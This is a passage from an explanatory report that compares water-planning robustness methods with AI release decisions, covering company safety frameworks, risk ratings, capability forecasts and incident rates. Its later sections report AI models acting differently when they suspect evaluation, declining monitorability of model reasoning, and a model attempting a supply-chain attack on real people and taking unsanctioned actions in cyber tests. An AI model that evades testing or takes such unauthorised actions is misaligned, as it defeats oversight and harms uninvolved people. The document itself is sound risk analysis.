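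He also noticed that the preprint left out an assumption that one of its authors, Jim Hall, had made in two earlier info-gap papers, namely that the true value probably lies near the best estimate. The assumption is reasonable for a river with decades of measurements, but harder to defend for the level of carbon dioxide at which an ocean current collapses.

### Nine ways to find more water in Sussex

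Roach and colleagues give the fullest account of a comparison. They studied part of Sussex, in south-east England, where Southern Water had listed nine possible new water sources. Their costs ranged from £3.2 million for a scheme to refill an existing reservoir in winter to £47.8 million for a new reservoir. A plan could start any of the nine in any of five decades.

The team based the floor on the existing system's record. A daily simulation of that system over the previous fifty years gave 20 days out of 18,263 on which the main reservoir fell too low, and a total shortfall of 388 million litres. Multiplying the fraction of bad days by the total shortfall gave a risk score of 0.425. Customers had accepted that record, so a plan passed in any future where it scored 0.425 or lower. This way of scoring involves a choice about how to weigh the frequency of bad days against the size of the shortfall.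 For example, 40 bad days with half the total shortfall would also score 0.425, but customers might not see the two as equal.

The team combined 72 river-flow sequences with four demand forecasts to make 288 futures. For info-gap, they ordered the futures by severity, started from the middle one, and spread outwards to neighbouring futures for as long as the plan kept passing. A plan's score was the share of the 288 futures that this search reached and in which the plan passed. They tested 28,000 randomly generated plans this way. The other method, robust optimisation, used a search algorithm to improve plans over 500 rounds and counted every future in which a plan passed, wherever it lay in the order.

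Info-gap needed more expensive plans at every level of robustness. Doing nothing scored zero, and reaching 2%, or about six futures, cost more than £60 million. The team attributes this to a blocking effect. They had ranked the river sequences by how badly each would hit the existing system, but a new plan can cope with a "severe" sequence and fail in a milder one whose drought comes before the new supply is ready. The search stops at that failure and never reaches the harsher futures that the plan would have survived.

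The difference in cost is weaker evidence about the two methods than it seems. The info-gap search reaches only some of the futures in which a plan passes, so a plan's info-gap score can never be higher than its robust optimisation score. If both searches were thorough, the info-gap plans were therefore bound to look at least as expensive for any given score. A plan with an info-gap score of 2% may have passed in far more than 2% of the futures.

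Every plan that scored above 60% under info-gap or robust optimisation included the winter refill scheme and a new river intake with a small reservoir. The info-gap plans usually added the large reservoir at the start. The robust optimisation plans usually began with a plant to reuse treated wastewater, then added underground storage or another river intake decades later.

| | Large reservoir at the start | Wastewater reuse, then two small schemes after 30 years |
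|---|---|---|
| Capital cost, future spending discounted at 3% a year | £61 million | £59 million |
| Extra supply at the start, million litres a day | 40.5 | 33.5 |
| Extra supply after 30 years, million litres a day | 40.5 | 43.5 |

The figures come from the study's list of options and exclude running costs. Both columns include the two schemes common to every plan. The reservoir protects against an early drought, but the other plan costs slightly less and ends with more water. Which plan is better depends on how likely an early drought is, which neither method estimates.

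Critics of info-gap worry that its results depend on the starting point, which the Sussex study also tested. Starting from a milder or more severe future changed the chosen plans little, especially above 50% robustness. A plan that works in most of the 288 futures will usually work in all three starting points. The problem was also fairly simple, with only nine options to combine, and Roach and colleagues recommend repeating the test on harder ones.

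Southern Water built the river intake, which was in use by 2015, and scheduled the refill scheme, the underground storage and the reuse plant for 2018, 2020 and 2026. Both robust methods would have added more water sooner. Roach and colleagues suggest that the five-year planning cycle encourages companies to put off large projects, which are hard to get past regulators. *Appendix C*, an official list of companies' proposed supplies, now includes a Southern Water reservoir on the River Adur in Sussex, to open in 2045. Southern Water would also share a much larger reservoir with Thames Water and Affinity Water from 2039.

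### Why measures of robustness disagree

In *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015), Jonathan Herman and colleagues tested several definitions of robustness on the water supply of the Research Triangle, a group of cities in North Carolina. Different definitions led to substantially different plans. Matteo Giuliani and Andrea Castelletti (2016) compared classical decision rules such as maximin and minimax regret on Lake Como in Italy, whose managers must prevent floods on the shore and supply water to farmers downstream. The choice of rule again affected which way of running the lake looked best.

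Cameron McPhail and colleagues explained why in *Robustness Metrics* (2018). For every measure, the analyst chooses how to score a plan in one future (by its result, its regret, or whether it meets a minimum), then which futures to count, and then how to combine the scores. An invented example shows the effect of these choices. Each entry in the first four rows is the percentage of demand that a plan meets.

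| | Reservoir | Wastewater reuse | Transfer from another river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild future | 100 | 94 | 99 |
| Moderate future | 92 | 88 | 98 |
| Dry future | 90 | 86 | 84 |
| Very dry future | 60 | 78 | 73 |
| Futures at or above a floor of 90 | **3** | 1 | 2 |
| Worst result | 60 | **78** | 73 |
| Largest regret | 18 | 10 | **6** |
| Average | 85.5 | 86.5 | **88.5** |

The reservoir meets the floor in the most futures, reuse does best under maximin, and the transfer does best on both regret and the average. All the measures use the same simulator and the same four futures, so they disagree only because they reflect different planner priorities. If the floor were 75, reuse would meet it in all four futures and the other plans in three, so reuse would rank first on that count too.

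Most measures agree when one plan does at least as well as another in every future. Measures that reward steady results are an exception, because they can rank a plan that always meets exactly half of demand above one that always does better but less steadily. Measures can also disagree when each plan does better in some futures, which is when a planner most needs advice.

Herman's team concluded that some common definitions of robustness can have unwanted consequences. They advised planners to search widely for plans instead of listing a few in advance, and to test which uncertainties matter instead of assuming they know. They preferred a floor with several requirements, carefully set by the people affected. This supports Mogensen and Thorstad's preference for a fixed floor, though the evidence comes from one region.

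### An agency in Southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency serves a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles and depends partly on imported water. Robert Lempert and David Groves (2010) used RDM to test its existing long-term plan. The plan became very expensive when rainfall dropped sharply at the same time as climate change cut imports more than expected and less rain soaked into the groundwater.

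In the model, the agency could avoid 72% of these high-cost futures by keeping the plan but reviewing it regularly and investing more if shortages threatened. Expanding groundwater storage and recycling sooner, with the same reviews, avoided more than 80%. The improvement therefore came mostly from being ready to change the plan rather than from choosing a better one at the start. These results assume that the agency would act when the warning signs appeared.

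RDM and a full probabilistic analysis give officials different information about the same decision. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* compares the two for an early upgrade against rising seas. The probabilistic analysis collects all the analysts' judgements before ranking the options. It came out against the early upgrade because upgrading early had a higher expected cost than waiting. RDM leaves more judgement to officials, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the analysis changed a decision.

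### The Colorado River

The largest official use of these methods concerns the Colorado River, on which about 40 million people depend. In 2012 the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the river's largest dams, and the seven states that share the river published a study of water supply and demand to 2060. In its middle estimate, demand would exceed supply by 3.2 million acre-feet (about 3.9 billion cubic metres) a year by 2060. RAND helped to simulate the river system in many thousands of possible futures and test it against minimum requirements, such as keeping the surface of Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, at least 1,000 feet above sea level.

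RAND found that Lake Mead was in danger if the river's long-term average flow was below 15 million acre-feet a year and flow during an eight-year drought averaged below 13 million. The study compared four packages of new supplies and water savings. All four reduced the number of futures in which the system failed, but none removed the danger. The study did not recommend any of them, and its findings were not binding.

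The river then entered the conditions that the 2012 study had identified as dangerous. Its natural flow has averaged a little over 12 million acre-feet a year since 2000. In August 2026 the U.S. Department of the Interior announced in *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* that Lake Mead and Lake Powell, the other main reservoir, had both just reached record lows. Lake Mead's previous record low, in 2022, was about 1,040 feet, so the lake is now only slightly above the study's floor. Gardner (2026), in *The Colorado River Basin Is Running Out of Water*, blames both promises of more water than the river carries and climate change, which reduces snowpack and increases evaporation. The study's warning came years in advance, but it did not get the states to agree on who should use less.

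The rules for sharing Colorado River shortages expire at the end of 2026. To prepare new ones, Reclamation put a planning tool online that let states, tribes and other groups design their own operating rules and see how often each rule met chosen minimums across many simulated futures. This let the groups argue from the same model, but the states still failed to agree. Cohen (2026), in *From 'draconian' to 'disappointed,' reactions flow in on new fed plan*, reports that the Interior Department published its final environmental study in July after years of stalled negotiations, and that three states could have to cut their water use. Snider (2026), in *Interior advances Colorado River plan with 'draconian' cuts for Arizona*, calls the approach cautious but says it may lead to lawsuits.

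The Interior Department signed its decision on 21 August 2026. The decision sets a ten-year framework with a wide range of permitted operations, but detailed rules for 2027 and 2028 only. Later rules will have to fit within the framework. In its announcement, the department said it based the two-year rules on the state of the river, the need to protect the two main dams, and ideas from the states' and tribes' proposals.

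The robustness analysis probably did more to frame the talks than to decide their outcome. The states were arguing mainly about who should take the cuts, and a lake-level score doesn't show how to divide them. Lake Mead could stay equally high whether deliveries to Arizona or use upstream were cut by a given amount. A short set of rules inside a flexible framework resembles the adaptive plans RAND recommends, but the department would also have had reason to write short rules if it could not get the states to agree on long ones.

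Official use of these methods is still rare. *Lost in Projection* (2026), a review of how climate risk assessments describe uncertainty, found only two assessments (8.3%) that brought robustness or adaptive planning into decision-making. One was Gibraltar's, which is based on where the territory is vulnerable rather than on a single emissions scenario.

### What water planners have that AI developers lack

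The Sussex team could replay fifty years of river flows through its model and count the days when the reservoir fell too low. An AI developer has no tested model that predicts the harm from misuse under given access rules, and no long record of similar releases to replay through one. So when the developer in the release example says that the true chance of an incident could be five times her estimate, she cannot base that figure on simulated releases.

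Her floor is also harder to observe. A gauge shows whether Lake Mead is above 1,000 feet, but nobody can measure whether a release does more good than harm on average. A year without a severe incident is very likely whether the annual chance of one is 1% or 5%, so it would barely help her tell which is true. Southern Water could also base its floor on service that customers had already accepted, but customers have no history with a new kind of model.

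Water planning and AI deployment share some difficulties. Experts disagree about which models of the climate, or of the spread of a dangerous ability, to trust. Decisions also affect parties who want different floors, such as a developer, a regulator and a rival firm. Decisions in both fields can be hard to reverse, since a water company cannot recover the money it has spent on a reservoir and a developer cannot recall a model once others have downloaded its weights. The Sussex plans show one way to limit this problem, by building the smaller schemes first and adding others later. That works for water because demand grows over decades and planners can watch it grow. A developer who releases a model in stages is relying on being able to detect misuse before she lifts the next limit.

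## How do AI developers and regulators decide on releases now?

The leading AI companies have no long record of releases to learn from, so they test what a new model can do and decide beforehand which abilities require which precautions. Each publishes a safety framework that sets capability thresholds, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, checks on who may use the model, and protection against theft of its weights, the numbers that training produces.

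A framework works as a performance floor if the company must hold back a model that falls short, however useful the model is. If enough benefit can make up for extra risk, the company is weighing the two instead.

### Anthropic's move from a floor towards a weighing

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set a minimum safety standard. The company promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of ability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Anthropic retained this promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

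Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Its reason, given in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, is that if one developer pauses while others go ahead, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to meeting the industry recommendations on its own, but they still look like minimum standards. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.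 Other thresholds cover help with making new weapons of this kind, sabotage by models that people trust with sensitive systems, and the automation of research.

The company commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and why. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. This process weighs benefits against harms, but the policy does not require the probabilities and values that an expected value calculation needs.

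A minimum safety standard applies in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies when a careless competitor is close behind, though Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

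Anthropic may also argue that its model adds little to a risk that other companies' models create anyway. If it relies on this argument when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

In the release example, suppose rivals' models already account for half of the estimated 1% chance of an incident. A broad release then adds only half a percentage point, and its expected value rises from 80 to 90. It still misses a floor that limits the total chance to 0.8%. The calculation is sound for one developer, but if ten developers each add half a point, the total reaches about 5%, even though each may have judged its own share acceptable. Counting only the added risk also requires an estimate of what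 rivals' models make possible, which can be wrong.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability levels. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" model could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A High model needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce this risk before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, which OpenAI must halt until it has specified what safeguards would be enough. The framework therefore sets a minimum standard, but relies on judgement instead of a number to decide what is sufficient. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a High model without comparable safeguards, but only if it announces the change and judges that it would not meaningfully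 increase the overall risk.

OpenAI had to apply the Critical level for the first time in 2026. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking ability in its next model, Astra, and was pausing work on it. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

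OpenAI released the model days later. According to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026), the company limited the released version to defensive security work and is opening the advanced functions in stages through a programme for defenders. This closely resembles the staged release in the running example.

When OpenAI could not rule out the dangerous ability, it acted as if the model might have it. This was cautious, but the release also depended on a judgement that the safeguards were good enough. To be equally cautious about the safeguards, the company would have to ask whether it could rule out their failure. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports one reason for doubt, which is that people had become substantially less able to monitor the model by reading its written reasoning.

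The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The company sets alert thresholds below them so that tests should flag a model before it reaches a critical level. It releases a model that has reached a critical level only after a governance body accepts the safety case, a written argument that the model is safe enough to release. Google DeepMind presents some of its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry because they do little good if other developers ignore them.

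| Framework | Condition for release | Effect of rivals' conduct | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Safeguards keep risk below acceptable levels | Anthropic could lower safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them | Floor with an exception |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The company judges that the benefits justify the risks | It must delay if it is clearly ahead, or if all its close rivals are careful | Weighing, with a floor in two situations |
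| OpenAI, 2025 | Safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | OpenAI can lower its requirements if it announces the change | Floor with an exception |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A governance body accepts the safety case | Some precautions are recommendations to the industry | Floor set by judgement |

### The European safety margin

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. For the most capable models, a signatory defines risk tiers in advance, based mainly on what a model can do, and justifies where it draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. It may go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must act, for example by restricting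 or withdrawing the model.

The company must include a safety margin in this judgement to allow for abilities the model gains after testing, abilities the tests missed, and users who get around the safeguards. The margin must also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been. No other current rule comes as close to requiring robustness.

Requiring a margin is still different from robust satisficing. In the running example, the chance of an incident stays within the 2% limit even if the developer's estimate is too low by a factor of two for the broad release or ten for the staged one. If the required margin is a factor of two, both releases pass, and she can choose the broad one for its higher expected value. If it is a factor of three, only the staged release passes. A robust satisficer would choose the staged release in both cases.

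The Code requires the margin to be appropriate to the risk but does not set its size. The company chooses both the tier and the margin, so a manager who wants a broad release can adjust either one. The EU's AI Office can question her reasons, but it has no standard margin to compare hers with.

### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It sets no limit on the probability of such an incident. Each company sets its own threshold, and the state can penalise a company for breaking its own rules.

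The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law. The New York act takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days.

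These laws can require more than a company's own policy. Anthropic keeps its legal duties in separate documents, so it can weigh benefits under its voluntary policy and still have to meet a regulator's stricter test. Governments can also stop a release under other laws. According to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page by the software vendor Bike4Mind, access to two Anthropic models was suspended in June 2026, three days after their launch, following a US export-control directive.

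### How Anthropic rated Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Filters on users' requests do little about the risk that the model itself might sabotage the work people give it. Anthropic rated that risk "low".

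Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the earlier Mythos 5, gives the fullest version of the argument behind the rating. The argument consists of eight claims, most of them rated in words. For example, models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities, and severe, undetected misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, the company's precautions would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

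Anthropic raised its overall rating from "very low" to "low" in September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" in November, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

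Raising the rating makes sense, since wider uncertainty around the same best estimate also raised the expected harm in the release example. But Anthropic's policy does not specify what follows from a rating of "very low" or "low", so an outsider cannot tell what rating would have stopped the release.

It is also hard to check how the ratings combine. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four narrower claims, each rating unknown misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". These claims rest on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training these models received, and tests of their behaviour. Suppose the odds of such misalignment start out even, and two of these grounds each reduce them by a factor of five. The probability falls to about 4% if the two are independent, but only to about 17% if the second repeats the evidence of the first.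 One possible link between the grounds is that models may recognise when people are testing them. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

Outsiders disagreed more about a different threshold, the automation of AI research. Anthropic counts it as reached if its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly part of the reason. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated the threshold as reached. He cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as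 3 times.

If that estimate measured the same thing as the threshold, an error of little more than 5% would put Anthropic over the threshold. The company can reasonably argue that the two measures differ. Doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress, and the July version of the policy excludes cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes. On that reading, AI could make research three times faster without crossing the threshold. A safety margin around the 1.9 would therefore not settle the dispute, which is about what to measure.

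### What researchers say is missing

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists unsolved problems at each stage of risk management without proposing solutions. These include how to set criteria for acceptable risk and which decision method suits high uncertainty. Companies therefore have no agreed method for choosing between setting safety floors and weighing risks against benefits.

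Existing standards define risk differently. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. That effect can be good or bad, so the standard leaves room for weighing benefits against harms. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and its users try to reduce that harm to an acceptable level. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to Guide 51 because protecting people is the main aim. A company that does the same has moved towards requiring a minimum level of safety.

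*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the people who sign off a release state what they understand about the decision, how it is framed, the system in its setting, and the case for its safety. They should be able to explain and challenge each part, predict what would happen if something changed, and list what they do not understand and whether it matters. The paper argues that a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but that a coherent argument may no longer show this now that companies work under time pressure and can use AI to write such documents.

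Under their method, she must also identify every simplification in the safety case and argue that it is "true enough" for the decision. This is close to asking how much model error the decision can tolerate. In the running example, the developer assumes that the limits on a staged release will work. At a floor of 0, that assumption is true enough as long as the chance of an incident is no more than fifteen times her estimate. She would notice the assumption by following the method, but she would still need to calculate the factor of fifteen.

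Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company's plan to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the system and its safety case as well as the documents. They wrote tests of a decision maker's understanding but did not give them to anyone, so nobody knows yet whether the tests can distinguish people who understand from those who have only read the summary.

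*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues, much as RAND does, that company policies give one organisation clear triggers for its own decisions but do little to prepare for failures that spread beyond it. The paper recommends RDM as a way to find such weaknesses. It also proposes a public registry in which companies, governments and operators of essential services would file plans for a shared set of scenarios. This would test how well they could respond after a safeguard failed, but not whether the company had been right to rely on that safeguard.

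### How wrong can the estimates be?

Most of these rules satisfice, in that a company goes ahead once its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's current policy does so less than the others, because enough benefit can justify more risk. None of the rules requires a company to choose the option that would remain acceptable under the largest error in its estimates.

Anthropic's early testing method included a sixfold buffer between current models and a capability threshold. The company removed the buffer in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large it should be. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the next biology threshold, but he asks what score would have put it over.

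Anthropic still uses margins without measuring them in this way. For Fable 5.1, it chose "a wider safety margin" for the classifiers that block dangerous requests, and accepted that they would also block some harmless ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards on an earlier model activated in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure gives an idea of how much the caution affects users, but not of how much more skilled an attacker would have to be to get through.

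The science is immature, which is a good reason not to insist on a factor of six but a weaker reason to publish no figure at all. A company can calculate how wrong its estimates could be before its conclusion changed, even if it does not know how wrong they are likely to be. The developer in the running example can report this break-even point for each release and let a regulator judge whether errors of that size are plausible. To do the same for a catastrophe, a company would first have to replace phrases such as "significantly more likely" with numbers, and none of the three companies' frameworks sets a maximum probability.

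## How wrong can the estimates behind an AI release be?

A regulator may learn that the broad release would break even if an incident were five times as likely as estimated, and the staged release if it were fifteen times as likely. She still has to decide whether errors that large are likely. Severe incidents are too rare to check the estimates directly, but people have recorded how far they misjudged new models' abilities and how often models took unauthorised actions in testing.

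### Forecasts of ability

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and models scored 53% a year before that. Both predictions were higher than most people's. Professional forecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

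The size of the FrontierMath error depends on the measure. The score was about three times the forecast. The share of problems left unsolved was 6% instead of 68%, an elevenfold error. Todd had expected models to reach 97% in 2030, so he was more than three years off. The error in time may matter most to a developer, because safeguards planned for 2030 would have been needed in 2026.

One-year forecasts have sometimes been accurate. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the median forecast for FrontierMath in a survey about 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, which was their largest miss and the one most relevant to misuse.

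Estimates also go out of date. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it triples in six months and grows tenfold in a year.

The horizon of any one model is much less certain than the trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her January 2026 forecast that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated one new model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. METR's November figure for the best public models is up to 27 hours. METR measured it on a new and harder set of tasks, so it doesn't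 show which of her guesses was better, but it is a reason to avoid overcorrecting after a surprise.

Two reanalyses explain some of the noise. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human working times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Equal multiples of task length therefore do not represent equal gains in ability. Info-gap users face the same difficulty when they decide which errors count as equal.

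There is also evidence of error in the opposite direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google measured on work inside their companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the group's standard for employees.

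So people have forecast benchmark scores too low, and have then read too much into them. The second error is somewhat reassuring about accidents and job losses, but less so about crime, because an employer needs work that is right most of the time, whereas an attacker who succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts.

### From the test to the world

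A developer can test a finished model's abilities instead of forecasting them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test hacking ability. Unlike some of AISI's earlier networks, it had no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it and that both newer models did so in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12. The network took five months to build, and AISI's chief executive had expected it to withstand attacks for much longer.

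Chance does not explain the jump. If Sol had failed all of, say, twelve attempts, its true success rate could still have been as high as about 22%, but not close to 100%. The jump also can't be described as a multiple of the earlier estimate, because an estimate based on Sol's success rate would have been 0%, and any multiple of 0 is 0. This problem matters more when deciding whether to train a model than when deciding whether to release it, because the developer can rerun the test on the new model before release.

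Even a test of the right model differs from public use. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no defenders responded to the attacks, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. All three make the models look more dangerous than they would be if an ordinary customer used them against a defended company.

Tests of a model's conduct have a different weakness because the model may notice that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings during its own audits and, according to cheema, found that awareness of being tested had shaped an actual choice in 43% of them, compared with 32% to 36% for three other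 recent models.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and never suspects one after release. If suspicion affects a share *w* of the test runs, the rate of misbehaviour after release is

$$p_{\text{release}}=\frac{p_{\text{test}}}{1-w}$$

The true rate is about 1.8 times the measured one if *w* is 43%, and 25 times if *w* is 96%. The larger figure is almost certainly too high, because a model can consider that it is in a test without behaving differently.

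A model's suspicion that its situation is not real can also make it behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) against real people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They advise testers to count such behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. A developer therefore cannot assume that correcting for suspicion always moves an estimate in the same direction, and the figure of 43% does not show which direction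 is right.

### How often do things go wrong?

An incident rate should be easier to estimate once incidents have happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, sampling error gives a range of roughly 11% to 35%, which is less than a factor of two either way.

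Other tests give very different rates. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which the company thought its models could have reached the internet. The search found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or one in 47,000. After a fourth case came to light, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found no others as serious. The four cases make a rate of about one in 120 million.

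An analyst who started from the 43 runs and one who started from the 141,000 records would estimate rates almost 10,000 times apart for what sounds like the same harm, and each could report a fairly narrow margin of error. The gap arises because AISI had deliberately connected its tests to the internet, while Anthropic's partner had done so by mistake, and many of the 141,000 records may have involved no connection. A developer needs a different rate for a release, when the safeguards are on but millions of people can try to get round them.

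Expert judgement does not close a gap like this when experts state probabilities in words. If a company means one in 200 by "very unlikely" and a regulator reads it as one in 20, they differ by a factor of ten before either has looked at the evidence. Numbers help, but outsiders cannot always check them. One example is METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

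The closest thing to a rare-event estimate that can be checked against the outcome comes from mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions, in about 2054. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast in July 2025 that it would happen far sooner, the AI critic Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy". Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need several years to validate the result. He had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%, and now calls that estimate woefully off. One event cannot prove that it was, since about one in fourteen events given a 7% chance should happen. But if the solution holds up, the researchers, whom a regulator would normally consult, had a median guess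 that was nearly three decades too late.

### Measured errors against factors of 5 and 15

The table applies these errors to the running example, assuming that the chance of an incident is wrong by the same factor as the quantity in the first column.

| Error | Factor | Which release falls below a floor of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's two benchmark forecasts | 2.3 to 2.9, too low | Neither |
| One model's time horizon, at the top of its interval | 5.5, too low | Broad |
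| A time horizon not updated for a year | 10, too low | Broad |
| Misbehaviour hidden by suspicion in 43% of test runs | 1.8, too low | Neither |
| Misbehaviour hidden by suspicion in 96% of test runs | 25, too low | Both |
| Horizons inferred from benchmarks, against real work | 33 to 41, too high | Neither |
| Rate of unauthorised access, between two sets of tests | Almost 10,000, either way | Both, if the developer used the lower rate |

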